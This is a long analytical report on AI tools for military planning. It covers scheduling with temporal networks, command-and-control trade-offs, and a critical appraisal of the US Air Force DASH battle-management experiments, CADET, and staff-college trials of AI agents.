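A dynamically controllable plan can adjust as events unfold, using only what has already happened. The second squadron could wait for the first aircraft to arrive, then take off within 25 minutes. If the first aircraft arrives at minute 35, the takeoff deadline moves from minute 50 to minute 60. Scheduling methods that don't check for dynamic controllability risk breaking time limits once the work is under way, according to *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (2024).

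Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) showed that a computer can verify dynamic control efficiently, a result they called unexpected because the software has to allow for every way events could turn out. Later researchers reduced the worst-case running time to the cube of the number of events. Running a plan can also be quick. Hunsberger (2013), in *Dynamic Controllability of STNUs*, explains that before the plan starts, software can convert a simple temporal network into a form in which each event, as it happens, changes only the time windows of its immediate neighbours.

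In real operations, planners must choose units without knowing exactly how long actions will take. Bhargava and Williams (2019) showed in *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* that checking dynamic control under these conditions is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it even harder than choosing the units alone. Designers of planning software may therefore have to simplify the problem, for instance by fixing the units first and then checking the timing.

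A plan that passes the check is reliable only if the ranges the staff entered are right. If the tug could take three hours, a plan that works for every arrival between 90 and 120 minutes may still fail. In war, the opponent has a reason to push durations outside their expected range, for example by harassing the tug.

### How one delay spreads

Suppose the tug's captain reports at minute 30 that the tug will be half an hour late and will arrive between minutes 120 and 150. The second aircraft must take off at minute 65 or later to be sure of staying until minute 150. But it must take off by minute 50, or by minute 60 at best, to be sure of relieving the first aircraft in time. No take-off time meets both limits, so the ship needs a third aircraft.

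If the second aircraft takes off at minute 50, it may have to leave the ship at minute 135, so the third has to take off by minute 100. The staff cannot wait to see whether the tug arrives early, because it will not arrive before minute 120.

But the third aircraft was due to take off at minute 90 to escort the supply convoy. If it guards the ship until the tug arrives at minute 150, it may not be home until minute 185. If it then needs an hour to refuel, it is ready at minute 245, more than two and a half hours late for the convoy. The convoy has to wait or sail without an escort. If it waits, the cyber team has to delay its operation against the radar. The satellite link also has to carry video for up to 20 minutes after its booking ends.

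A smaller delay might have no effect. If the tug were delayed by ten minutes, a second aircraft taking off between minutes 45 and 50 would still cover the ship, and nobody else would have to change anything. Planners can use a temporal network to find this slack and see which delays would use it up, which is hard to do with a matrix.

When a delay breaks the plan, the staff has to decide what to give up. Efficient methods exist for adjusting a broken network until it works again, but keeping as many of the original time limits as possible is a different problem. Fichte, Groven and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Satisfiability of Simple Temporal Problems*, treat it as NP-hard even when there is no choice of which military units to use. The running time of one of their algorithms depends on the number of events and the largest number in the limits, so planning in quarter-hours instead of minutes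 could make the problem easier.

Counting the limits a plan keeps is also a poor way to judge it, because the commander may care more about one convoy than about five routine patrols. Planners can give important limits more weight, but someone has to choose the weights, and the right weights may change during the operation.

Air Force experiments provide some evidence that AI tools can handle these considerations together. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account of the trial at Nellis, Henley reports that the tools considered fuel, time limits and routes. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, gives the example of a bomber with several possible approaches to a target. Each approach carries different risks and needs its own timed combination of cyber support, reconnaissance, refuelling and suppression of air defences. The simulation could not fully represent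 weather, so people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The trial is therefore better evidence that software can draw up a timed plan than that it can keep one current when conditions change continuously.

### Units that cannot change plans as fast as software

A program could recalculate the ship plan every few seconds, but crews cannot follow changes at that rate. Suppose two aircraft can guarantee cover until minute 135, and a third needs an hour's preparation. If the forecast for the tug's latest arrival keeps shifting between minutes 130 and 140, software that always issues the best current plan will order the third aircraft, cancel it and order it again. Each plan is correct on the latest forecast, but the changes leave the crew unsure whether to fuel the aircraft.

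To reduce this instability, planners can freeze the next hour of the plan, so that software changes it only if a limit is about to be broken. They can also penalize each change, so that a new plan must be clearly better to replace the old one. Or they can leave more slack from the start, for instance by preparing the third aircraft as soon as the tug looks doubtful. All three measures reduce efficiency or slow the response, and how much of either is worth giving up depends on how long the units take to react. In the example, the third aircraft needs an hour's preparation and has to take off by minute 100, so it must be ordered by minute 40, and a better plan that depends on it is too late if it comes after that.

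Tight timing can also make a plan fragile. Marine Corps University warns planners not to use the matrix to script their subordinates' actions too closely, because a plan whose parts depend too tightly on each other cannot absorb the friction and uncertainty of war. Optimisation can make this worse, because a program that minimises waiting time will tend to remove slack unless its designers treat slack as worth keeping.

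### Lost communications

Frequent revisions also create a risk that units will work from different versions of the plan. If the second squadron has the latest version and the cyber team does not, their actions may clash even though each version is consistent on its own. Jamming makes this more likely, and an opponent has most reason to jam communications when the plan is changing.

One remedy is to divide the plan in advance into parts that different units can carry out without hearing from each other. This is called temporal decoupling, and Hunsberger and Posenato note that efficient methods for it exist. In the ship example, the second squadron can safely take off at any time between minutes 35 and 50 without news of the first aircraft. If it heard that the first aircraft had arrived, it might be able to wait until minute 60, so it gives up as much as ten minutes of flexibility to avoid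 depending on the radio.

Decoupling is harder when the units' tasks also have uncertain durations. *Managing Temporal Uncertainty Under Limited Communication* (Stedl, 2004) models teams of robots that often cannot communicate while carrying out a plan and do not control how long many of their tasks take. *Solving Dynamic Controllability Problem of Multi-Agent Plans with Uncertainty* (Casanova, Pralet and colleagues) develops a form of temporal network in which each agent acts only on what it can see itself. Both approaches suit military operations better than a network in which everyone sees every event, but they can only prepare for events that somebody put in the plan. If the tug sinks, the second squadron needs either a new order or enough understanding of the commander's purpose to act without one.

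### Who has the authority to act

Software may find a plan that nobody present has the authority to carry out. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint to Ensure Mission Dominance*, Henley quotes Ohlund after a later experiment that combined several AI tools. Ohlund says an air battle manager "doesn't have the authority to execute a space or cyber effect"; the manager's job is to prepare the information and package the options for the general. He wants computers to do that work so that the right commander gets a better choice of options sooner.

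In the ship example, a battle manager might be able to reassign the third aircraft within minutes, but moving the cyber operation and extending the satellite booking would need other people's agreement. If those people take an hour to reply, the revised plan cannot be used for an hour, however quickly the software produced it.

A temporal network can include such approvals as actions of uncertain length. Suppose the cyber team needs between 10 and 90 minutes to get permission for a new start time. For an operation at minute 120, the team has to submit the request by minute 30, when news of the tug's delay arrives. Planners therefore have reason to ask for permission early, or to get approval beforehand for several start times. Both options require the people with authority to be willing to grant permission on those terms.

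Specialists from different services can coordinate faster when they work in the same room. In another of these experiments, a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew, according to the U.S. Air Force. Such a crew can spot a conflict between air and space plans sooner. Its leader's authority to change both plans depends on what the two chains of command have delegated, which a laboratory experiment does not determine.

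### Central re-planning and mission command

Software that adjusts every unit's timing from a single headquarters is hard to reconcile with mission command, in which the commander sets the goal and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Armies value mission command partly because subordinates can keep going when orders do not reach them.

American officers argued about a similar tension long before AI planning tools existed. The Marine Corps had adopted manoeuvre warfare, which relies on surprise and the initiative of junior commanders, and then introduced synchronisation techniques. McKenzie's *Fighting in the Real World* presented these techniques as a better way to practise manoeuvre warfare. Schmitt's *Out of Sync with Maneuver Warfare* took the other side, and several contributors to the debate held that synchronisation and manoeuvre warfare were incompatible.

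The Marine Corps Gazette's *Misunderstanding Synchronization* blames much of the trouble with synchronisation on how army staffs work. Short of time, they perfect one plan based on an unrealistic picture of the enemy, and commanders treat the finished synchronisation matrix as something they only have to carry out. The article argues that synchronisation should be a continuing process that reconciles detailed planning with freedom for subordinates. Faster software could help staffs keep several plans ready, but it would not correct their picture of the enemy, and a precise timetable could make a poor guess look more certain than it is.

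Suppose the tug is late reaching the ship and communications fail at minute 40. A squadron whose only order is to launch the second aircraft at minute 45 will launch it and do nothing more. A squadron that knows the commander wants the ship guarded until the tug has it under tow will send a third aircraft if it hears nothing more. But it may not know that the third aircraft was meant for the convoy, or that the convoy matters more. Headquarters knows both and could have made the better choice if its message had got through.

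Central re-planning is most useful where several units need the same scarce aircraft, tanker or satellite link, and where communications are likely to keep working. Mission command is safer where units can act without taking resources from each other, or where an opponent can cut them off from headquarters. Most operations involve both situations, so a headquarters has to decide which parts of a plan to control closely.

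Software could support either approach. It could send the squadron the whole window from minute 35 to minute 50, along with the reason for it and the commander's purpose, instead of an exact take-off time. The squadron could then choose its own time and would know which limits it must not break. Wider windows give subordinates more freedom, and designers could set an optimiser to make them as wide as possible. Whether commanders would accept the extra slack, or would use better information to supervise their subordinates more closely, depends on command habits rather than on the scheduling algorithm.

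In *Beyond Linear Planning* (2025), two serving officers, Lieutenant Colonel Jani Liikola and Commander Petteri Blomvall, argue that groups of AI agents could make planning continuous and decentralised by revising plans in real time and coordinating without a central controller. They point out that surprise is brief and that exploiting it requires decentralised command. Their argument is conceptual and draws on historical cases such as the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940. A practical difficulty remains because agents at different headquarters that lose contact may assign the same aircraft to two places, even if each revises the plan sensibly.

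### Next Generation Command and Control

Both approaches work better when news reaches the people who need it quickly and reliably. Next Generation Command and Control, which the U.S. Army is testing with its 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions, is meant to improve this by giving every level of a division access to the same data. In the ship example, a shared system could let the squadron, the convoy and the cyber team all see the tug's delay at the same time.

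Osborn (2026), writing for the defence news site Warrior, claims that the system has cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from minutes to "milliseconds". Elsewhere in the same article, he says the time has fallen from minutes to seconds, and the two versions differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division tells him that calls for artillery fire are now faster and more accurate, and that the division can work at speeds it could not reach before. Neither Rangel nor the other officer quoted gives a figure. Osborn does not specify when timing started and stopped, how many trials there were or how long the same work took with the old system.

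One computer could plausibly process a message or match a target to a weapon on a list in a few milliseconds, but the whole sequence from detection to attack must take longer. A signal takes about 240 milliseconds to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit and back down, a person needs at least several seconds to check a target, and an artillery shell can be in the air for tens of seconds. Osborn's other version gives the time in seconds, but that figure would also need a definition before anyone could compare it with a staff's performance.

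Rangel's account still usefully describes what users value, which is having current information at every level. Osborn also describes Curtiss-Wright software that translates between military data links. It connected four kinds of link during a multinational exercise led by the German air force. Such translation removes one cause of delay and confusion between units. To show how much the Army's system improves timing across domains, a trial would have to measure the time from when something like the tug's delay is reported to when every affected unit has acknowledged a new plan that it can carry out.

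## The US Air Force tests of machines against human planners

Since April 2025 the U.S. Air Force has held five experiments in which battle managers, the operators who assign aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight, worked on simulated problems with and without AI tools. These experiments are the main public evidence that software produces usable options faster than people do. The Nellis trial cited in the case for machine speed was the third. The evidence for speed is fairly strong on small tactical problems, but the evidence for quality is weaker, mostly because of who took part and which figures the Air Force released.

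Four of the events belong to the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, an experimental unit at Nellis, hosts them at an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. Over about two weeks, software developers watch battle managers at work, write a tool for one kind of decision and improve it with the battle managers' advice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes the Air Force model of command and control that the decisions come from. The first three events covered three successive decisions: what to do about an object of interest, which weapon or other system to use, and which supporting actions the operation needs.

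Colonel John Ohlund, whose Air Force team leads the experiments, told Osborn (2026, *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack*) that the organisers wanted to know whether AI was ready, whether companies had usable tools and how good the output was. The experiments also help the Air Force decide what software to buy and write the requirements for it.

### DASH-1: deciding what to do

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first event, held in April 2025. Four companies and one military team wrote software for American and Canadian air battle managers. Given something on the battlefield, the software had to suggest actions that were possible, permissible and desirable, such as an attack, a rescue or a resupply.

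The battle managers first worked through a simulated fight with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. The average time to a decision fell to a seventh of what it had been. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the Air Force team, said that the machines' errors were comparable to human error after about a week of coding.

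Cannon called this an initial analysis, and Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported it as one. Neither account includes the times in minutes, the number of crews or the error rate.

Practice may explain part of the gain. The crews always did the run without software first, so by the second run they had more experience with this kind of problem. They had also spent part of the event advising the developers. If half the crews had started with the software, the organisers could have separated its effect from that of practice.

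The sevenfold figure also describes people working with the software, while the error figure describes the software's own answers. The crews might have corrected some of those errors or added others, and the Air Force has not published how often the crews' final decisions were wrong.

### DASH-2: matching weapons to targets

In July 2025 six companies and a military team built tools to pick the best available system for destroying a target. DefenseScoop visited the event for its article *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told the reporter that the task is slow because a single target may need one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. The available systems also included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers,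 satellites and cyber capabilities.

The developers tested their code in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the battle managers. When a task arrived, the software ranked the systems that could carry it out and in many cases gave reasons. At the end, teams of people alone competed against teams that had the software, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

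Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the Air Force team, told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. In a one-hour run, two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems.

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, but Claude said that its options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of the software assigning a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not detect it. Both statements can be true if people's options failed about as often, but the Air Force released no failure rate for people in this event.

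The Air Force did release one figure for a machine. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. That is encouraging for developers who had only two weeks, but it also means that one omission made at least a fifth of the output invalid. Software without a rule about cloud will repeat the same mistake every time the weather is bad, whereas a tired crew may make it only once. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors of this kind are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

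Claude replied that a two-week sprint leaves no time to build in all the checks, and that development for real use would take longer. He still expected that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to confirm that the options are viable.

### Several speed ratios from one event

Depending on the figures a writer picks, the software in DASH-2 was anywhere from 16 to 400 times faster than people.

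| What the ratio compares | People | Software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a batch of options, from Claude's figures | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120 |
| Options per minute, from the same figures | 0.19 | 75 | 400 |
| Time for one task, from an airman's estimate and the official account | About 10 minutes | Under 10 seconds | More than 60 |
| Speed of recommendations, according to Ohlund | Not published | Not published | 16 |
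| Number of solutions, according to Ohlund | Not published | Not published | 30 |

The software took eight seconds and the people took sixteen minutes, so its latency was 120 times lower. Its throughput was 400 times higher, because it produced 1.25 options a second while the people produced one every 320 seconds. Breaking Defense calculated this second ratio and reported it as the speed at which AI generates attack plans. A commander who needs one good plan benefits from the lower latency, but the extra options are valuable only if some of them are better than the first few.

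Ohlund's 16-fold gain is harder to reconcile with Claude's numbers. If people took 16 minutes, the software would have taken one minute at that rate, not eight seconds. Ohlund may have averaged in slower tools, or counted the time a crew took to read the list and choose from it. The Air Force has not published the calculation.

His figure of 30 times as many solutions also seems inconsistent with the output of two of the tools. At three options every 16 minutes, a crew would produce about 11 in an hour. Thirty times that is about 340, far below the 6,000 that each of those tools produced. The numbers would be consistent if those two tools were exceptional and a typical one generated a few hundred.

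Time spent checking options would change the ratios far more than invalid options would. If 70 per cent of the software's options worked and all of the people's did, the throughput ratio would fall from 400 to 280. If people made errors at the same rate, it would stay at 400. But a crew that spent one minute checking each of the ten options would need a little over ten minutes, and its lead over the 16-minute crew would shrink from 120-fold to about 1.6-fold.

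### DASH-3: building a tactical course of action

The third event, in September 2025, came closest to planning in the ordinary sense. Six companies and a military team wrote tools to generate what the Air Force calls battle courses of action, which are sequences of steps that carry out a commander's intent. Such sequences are much smaller in scope than a division's plan for crossing a river. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a Navy vessel adrift. American, Canadian and British operators had an hour for problems that crossed several domains.

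Henley reports that the AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute. The best tool's options were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time. Human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard. The organisers watched the software for hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) and saw none.

The official speed figures again do not quite agree. Ohlund said that the machines were "up to 90% faster". If he meant that they took 90 per cent less time, they were ten times as fast and needed nearly two minutes where people needed 19. But cutting 19 minutes to under one saves about 95 per cent of the time or more, making the machines at least 19 times as fast. The account also does not establish that the best tool was among the fastest, because it gives the "under one minute" time for AI systems in general and the 97 per cent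 figure for one company's product.

The pass rates are also hard to interpret because a commander carries out only one plan. If a crew offered three courses of action, as people did in DASH-2, and each had an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, at least one would be viable 86 per cent of the time. The true figure could be well below that, because errors by the same crew are unlikely to be independent, and the crew would still have to recognise which plan was viable. Pass rates also don't measure how good the viable plans were. The best human plan could have been better or worse than the software's best, and the Air Force has not released a comparison.

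Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who was sceptical at first, described some of the machine's output as "80% solutions" that gave the crew a good foundation. Her description suggests that operators expected to do further work on at least some of the plans.

### MASH and the DASH event of July 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a larger event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. Six companies and a military team again took part, and Space Force members worked alongside the Air Force's battle managers. Each simulation linked three tools from different developers, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The first identified what needed attention, the second matched capabilities to it, and the third generated courses of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the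 data between them.

Combining the tools is a harder test than running each alone, because any mistake in the first two steps carries into the third. If each step were right 90 per cent of the time and errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time. The Air Force has not published an error rate for the combined tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled those of the previous events.

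Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but completed five or six with the tool. This is one participant's estimate after a week of practice, but it describes tasks that a crew finished. It is also close to the sevenfold gain in DASH-1, the other figure that clearly covers people and software together. The ratios of 120 and 400 cover only the software's part of the work. The events had different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but gains of five to seven times are probably a better guide than those ratios to what a crew would notice.

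The most recent event took place in July 2026, and Henley (2026) reported it on 8 September. According to a caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, the task was to automate recommendations for action against targets and generate rapid courses of action. Experienced operators from the squadron wrote the scenarios, which included geographic and logistical problems and changes to the rules of engagement during the fight.

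Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* refers to quantitative data from the event but gives no times, error rates or viability scores. It quotes Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the research laboratory, as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. Ohlund says the experiments have begun to draw on game theory, using ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such problems would make the tests more realistic, but they should also make viability harder to score, since experts may disagree about the right trade-off.

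### The people in the comparison

DASH-3 produced the most striking result, but Ohlund was cautious about how much to conclude from it. He told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately pushed the operators beyond their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, however, Ohlund described the group as a whole as a good mix of junior and senior operators.

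A working headquarters would normally give an electronic warfare problem to someone who knows electronic warfare, so 48 per cent is a poor estimate of what a full staff would achieve. The two earlier events support this. In both, the organisers judged that the machines made errors about as often as people did, and the only machine score they released was 70 per cent. Human planners probably did not become much worse between July and September, so their low score is more likely due to the harder, less familiar task.

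The organisers reasonably answer that war will present such problems whether or not the operators have trained for them. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's planning model, told DefenseScoop that battle managers have to find solutions that go beyond Air Force equipment. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, agreed. He said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and the software was valuable because it suggested options he would not have considered. The tests therefore support the claim that AI can help an air specialist with a multi-domain problem, but they do not establish that it plans better than a team with a specialist from each domain.

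Ohlund also defends the stress and time pressure as part of a realistic setting. This defence is stronger, since battle managers do work under pressure and software is unaffected by it. But the pressure suits a test of battle management better than a test of staff planning, where people may have a day or more to find their mistakes.

### Preparing the data

Before the simulation, the operators and the developers of the AI tools received the same briefing package of around 20 pages. It covered the commander's intent and included spreadsheets on missiles, jammers and other equipment, with the probability that each would defeat a given target. Breaking Defense reports that people often felt overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered details, while Ohlund said the computer does not forget.

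The tests used an unclassified approximation of the real data, because clearing new software for classified networks can take months and the organisers wanted companies and allies to be able to take part. This weakened the comparison, since operators who know how their own equipment performs had to work from unfamiliar numbers. The software had no such prior knowledge and, as the article notes, no staff training, but it could look up every number in the package.

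The company behind the 97 per cent score had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into something its program could use. The "under one minute" figure excludes the time this took. Suppose it took 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. If the program saved 18 minutes per problem, it would have to solve about 133 problems to make up that time. The preparation would be worthwhile in a long campaign with stable data, but hard to justify in a crisis where the data changes daily.

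The problems in DASH-2 suggest what can happen with less preparation. Mohan said that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force could organise its data better. One industry team asked the government to release the data formats earlier.

The clean data may also help explain why nobody saw hallucinations in DASH-3. A tool that works from a small, verified set of figures is less likely to make up a missile's range. The finding applies only to tools given such data, and Ohlund warned that language models still pose risks if they have not learned military jargon and acronyms.

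DASH-3 also simplified the weather, which people had to add by hand. Claude's example of a bad option in DASH-2 was a weapon that did not suit the weather. DASH-3 was therefore a poor test of whether developers had corrected that kind of mistake, and a score of 97 per cent could fall if the simulation included changing cloud. Ohlund says the Air Force is committed to adding weather data to future models.

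### The best tool against the typical crew

The comparison of 97 with 48 per cent is between the most successful of several tools and human performance in general. The Air Force has not released the other tools' scores, their average or the best human crew's score, and it did not name the companies. Breaking Defense reports only that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the people did.

Judging the winning tool by the score that made it the winner overstates how good it is. If seven tools each had a true viability rate of 80 per cent and each submitted 30 plans, their scores would still differ by chance, and the highest would average close to 90 per cent. To measure the winner's true rate, the Air Force would have to test it again on new problems.

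Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. If 97 per cent is a rounded proportion, the best tool must have produced at least 29 scored options, and by the same reasoning the people produced at least 21. Even with samples that small, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would run from about 83 to 99 per cent for the tool and from 28 to 68 per cent for the people. These intervals assume that the options are independent, but options from the same crew or program are not. A bigger sample would not remove the larger doubts, which concern how the operators were chosen, how the data were prepared and how the winner was selected.

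The Air Force's scoring of the plans is hard to assess because the published accounts do not identify the judges or their criteria for "viability and tactical validity". It is also unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. This matters because a polished format could sway them, and an organisation that hopes to buy a tool has some interest in its success.

### People, machines and the two together

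In the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Frost said the tools are "not perfect" and will assist battle managers, not replace them. She also predicted that teams of people and machines would outperform any person or machine working alone.

Testing that prediction requires comparing three groups on the same problems: people alone, the software alone, and a team of people using the software. The published results never cover all three. They include a decision time for the team in DASH-1 and viability scores for people and for the best machine in DASH-3, but no viability score for a team's final plans in any event.

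Research in other fields suggests that the missing comparison could change the conclusion. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reviews a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one case the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. The combination fell short mainly in tasks where people and software had to reach a decision together, and did well in some other kinds of work. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reports a similar pattern in clinical data, where doctors with a model's help outperformed doctors without it but not the model alone.

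Few of these tasks resemble air battle management, and an average over many experiments does not predict how a particular team will perform. Still, under the conditions in DASH-3, a team could plausibly do worse than the software alone. Operators who struggle to devise a viable plan in an unfamiliar domain may also struggle to recognise the machine's bad plans. Frost's prediction may hold for specialists, who can see the cloud problem and fix it, but not for novices.

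### No published technical report

The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data in DASH-2 on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork. The laboratory does not appear to have published a technical paper on any of the five events. Public information about the results comes mainly from press releases by one public affairs office and interviews with the organisers, with some reporting from the events.

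Zall acknowledged to DefenseScoop that the organisers were "not professional scientists", though they were trying to use the scientific method. Quick and imperfect trials may be good enough for choosing which software to develop further. Ohlund does not claim more than that for DASH-3, since he told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

By July 2026 the laboratory had software that assessed each run as it happened, with and without the companies' tools. It probably holds much of the data outside researchers would need to check the claims, including the times for each run and the results for every tool.

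## Tests of AI in the slower work of a headquarters

The Air Force trials used problems that a crew could finish within an hour. A brigade or division staff has to read a long order before it starts, spends a day or more on one problem, and produces a document that hundreds of people will act on. Military schools, units and laboratories have tried AI on parts of this work, and most of the time savings they report are much smaller than the Air Force's. Their tests are also weaker as experiments, because few timed a staff without AI on the same problem.

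### CADET and RAID

Programs that fill in the details of a plan are older than language models. Around 2000, the US Army and the research agency DARPA paid for CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool. A planner gave CADET a sketch of a brigade's course of action. The program broke the main actions into smaller tasks, assigned units to them, estimated the time and supplies needed, added likely enemy reactions, and set out the result as a synchronisation matrix. It used stored rules and search rather than learning from data.

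CADET's developers, led by Alexander Kott, described a test of the software in *Toward Practical Knowledge-Based Tools for Battle Planning and Scheduling* (2002). They ran CADET on the same sketches that human staffs had used to draw up matrices for five brigade attacks in past exercises. A retired officer lightly edited the output. Nine serving officers then graded both sets of matrices without knowing which came from the software, and the average grades were almost the same.

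CADET took less than two minutes per matrix, and the editor took about 20. Experienced observers estimated that a human staff would need four or five officers for three or four hours, or about 16 hours of labour. On those figures, the software cut labour by a factor of about 40 and elapsed time by a factor of 8 to 11. Excluding the editing would inflate the reduction in elapsed time to a factor of 90 to 120.

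Nobody timed the human staffs, so these ratios depend on the observers' estimate. People had also already made the hardest choice, which was the sketch. Still, the blind grading makes this a better test of quality than most recent ones. More than 20 years later, staffs still usually work out the matrix by hand, so a good laboratory result was not enough to change how headquarters work.

DARPA's next attempt, RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), began in 2004 and tried to predict what an enemy in a city would do next. In simulated urban battles, the commander had support from the software in some runs and from a human staff in others. The tests mainly measured the accuracy of the predictions and the result of the battle, so they are weaker evidence of how many hours a staff can save.

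### Mission analysis by 14 students and by two

The most direct recent comparison took place at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes how 14 students carried out mission analysis in the ordinary way, with very little help from AI. Two other students used four AI agents, which they set up on Palantir's Vantage platform, to prepare a parallel briefing.

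The 14 students took about five hours. The times listed for their analysis, slides and rehearsals add up to five and a half, so some of the work may have overlapped. The pair took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the briefing, which made them about two and a half times as fast. The saving in labour could be far larger, at four person-hours compared with up to 70, but the students were probably not all busy throughout.

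The pair's briefing was incomplete, however. Small Wars Journal rates it as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The agents described the terrain and the enemy's likely positions accurately in words but could not draw them, and the intelligence section scored only 30 per cent. The briefing also lacked a risk assessment, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions. But the agents' mission statement was clearer and more concise than the one the 14 students wrote.

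The briefing was therefore still incomplete after two hours, and nobody measured how much longer the pair would have needed to add the maps and the risks. A second briefing might have gone faster, because the pair could have reused much of the set-up. The agents ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, so newer models might also do somewhat better at graphics.

The scoring also has problems. A score of 100 per cent meant an exact match with the human briefing, so the scale could not show that a product was better than the human one. The article names no independent scorer, and one of its authors teaches at the college where the other was a student. Each side had only one team, so the result could also reflect who was on each team.

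Randomly assigning a larger number of people would reduce that last problem. For a related task, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly assigned 30 participants to analyse the same data with or without a proprietary AI tool. A staff college has enough students to run a similar experiment on planning.

### The claim of 36 per cent

Scale AI advertises a gain on the same step. Its product page, *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, lists "mission and mission analysis" as "36% faster" but gives no sample, date or evaluator. In its sponsored advertisement, the company applies the same figure to "strategic and operational planning time", a much bigger claim because mission analysis is only one part of planning.

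*Media Monitor* (2026), a short item on the website Newsroom America, gives the fullest version. It reports that "a leading defense research organization" tested the tool independently, and that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. The item credits Breaking Defense with the news, but much of it describes a Scale AI eBook in terms close to the company's own advertisement.

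None of these three pages names the evaluator, and no report by it appears to be public, so readers cannot tell how many teams took part, how the evaluator assigned people to them, who judged the quality or what the control groups had to work with. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, but the public versions of the claim do not link the figure to that exercise. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a July paper for European governments, calls such agents "already proven" in American pilots and leaves the operational evidence to later papers.

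The number is plausible. It is well below the college's result, and a company would probably advertise a more impressive figure from an independent test if it had one. If control groups did take part, the design was also better than the college's.

The phrase "36 per cent faster" could mean that the teams took 36 per cent less time than the control groups, which would make them about 1.6 times as fast. It could also mean that they worked 1.36 times as fast, which would save only 26 per cent of the time.

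The effect on a whole plan would be smaller still. Under the American army's rules of thumb, receipt of mission and mission analysis take 30 to 35 per cent of a headquarters' planning time. Cutting both by 36 per cent would save at most about 13 per cent of the total, or three of the 24 hours that the division had in the river-crossing example. The commands that use Thunderforge plan on a different scale and with different procedures, so these steps may take a different share of their time, but the percentage saved on the whole plan would still be smaller than the percentage saved on these steps.

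### More turns in a wargame

Most American divisions skip the wargame for lack of time, so a faster one might restore a missing step instead of shortening the process. The U.S. Army's staff college tried this on 12 November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes two groups of 16 officers who had spent three days developing courses of action for a large joint force in the Indo-Pacific.

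An AI agent acted as the umpire. In each turn, the staff sections entered their units' tasks and locations in a fixed-format spreadsheet. The agent replied with 800 to 1,200 words on losses, new positions, fuel and what each side had discovered. The officers questioned the result, corrected it if necessary and began the next turn. A turn took 15 to 25 minutes on average.

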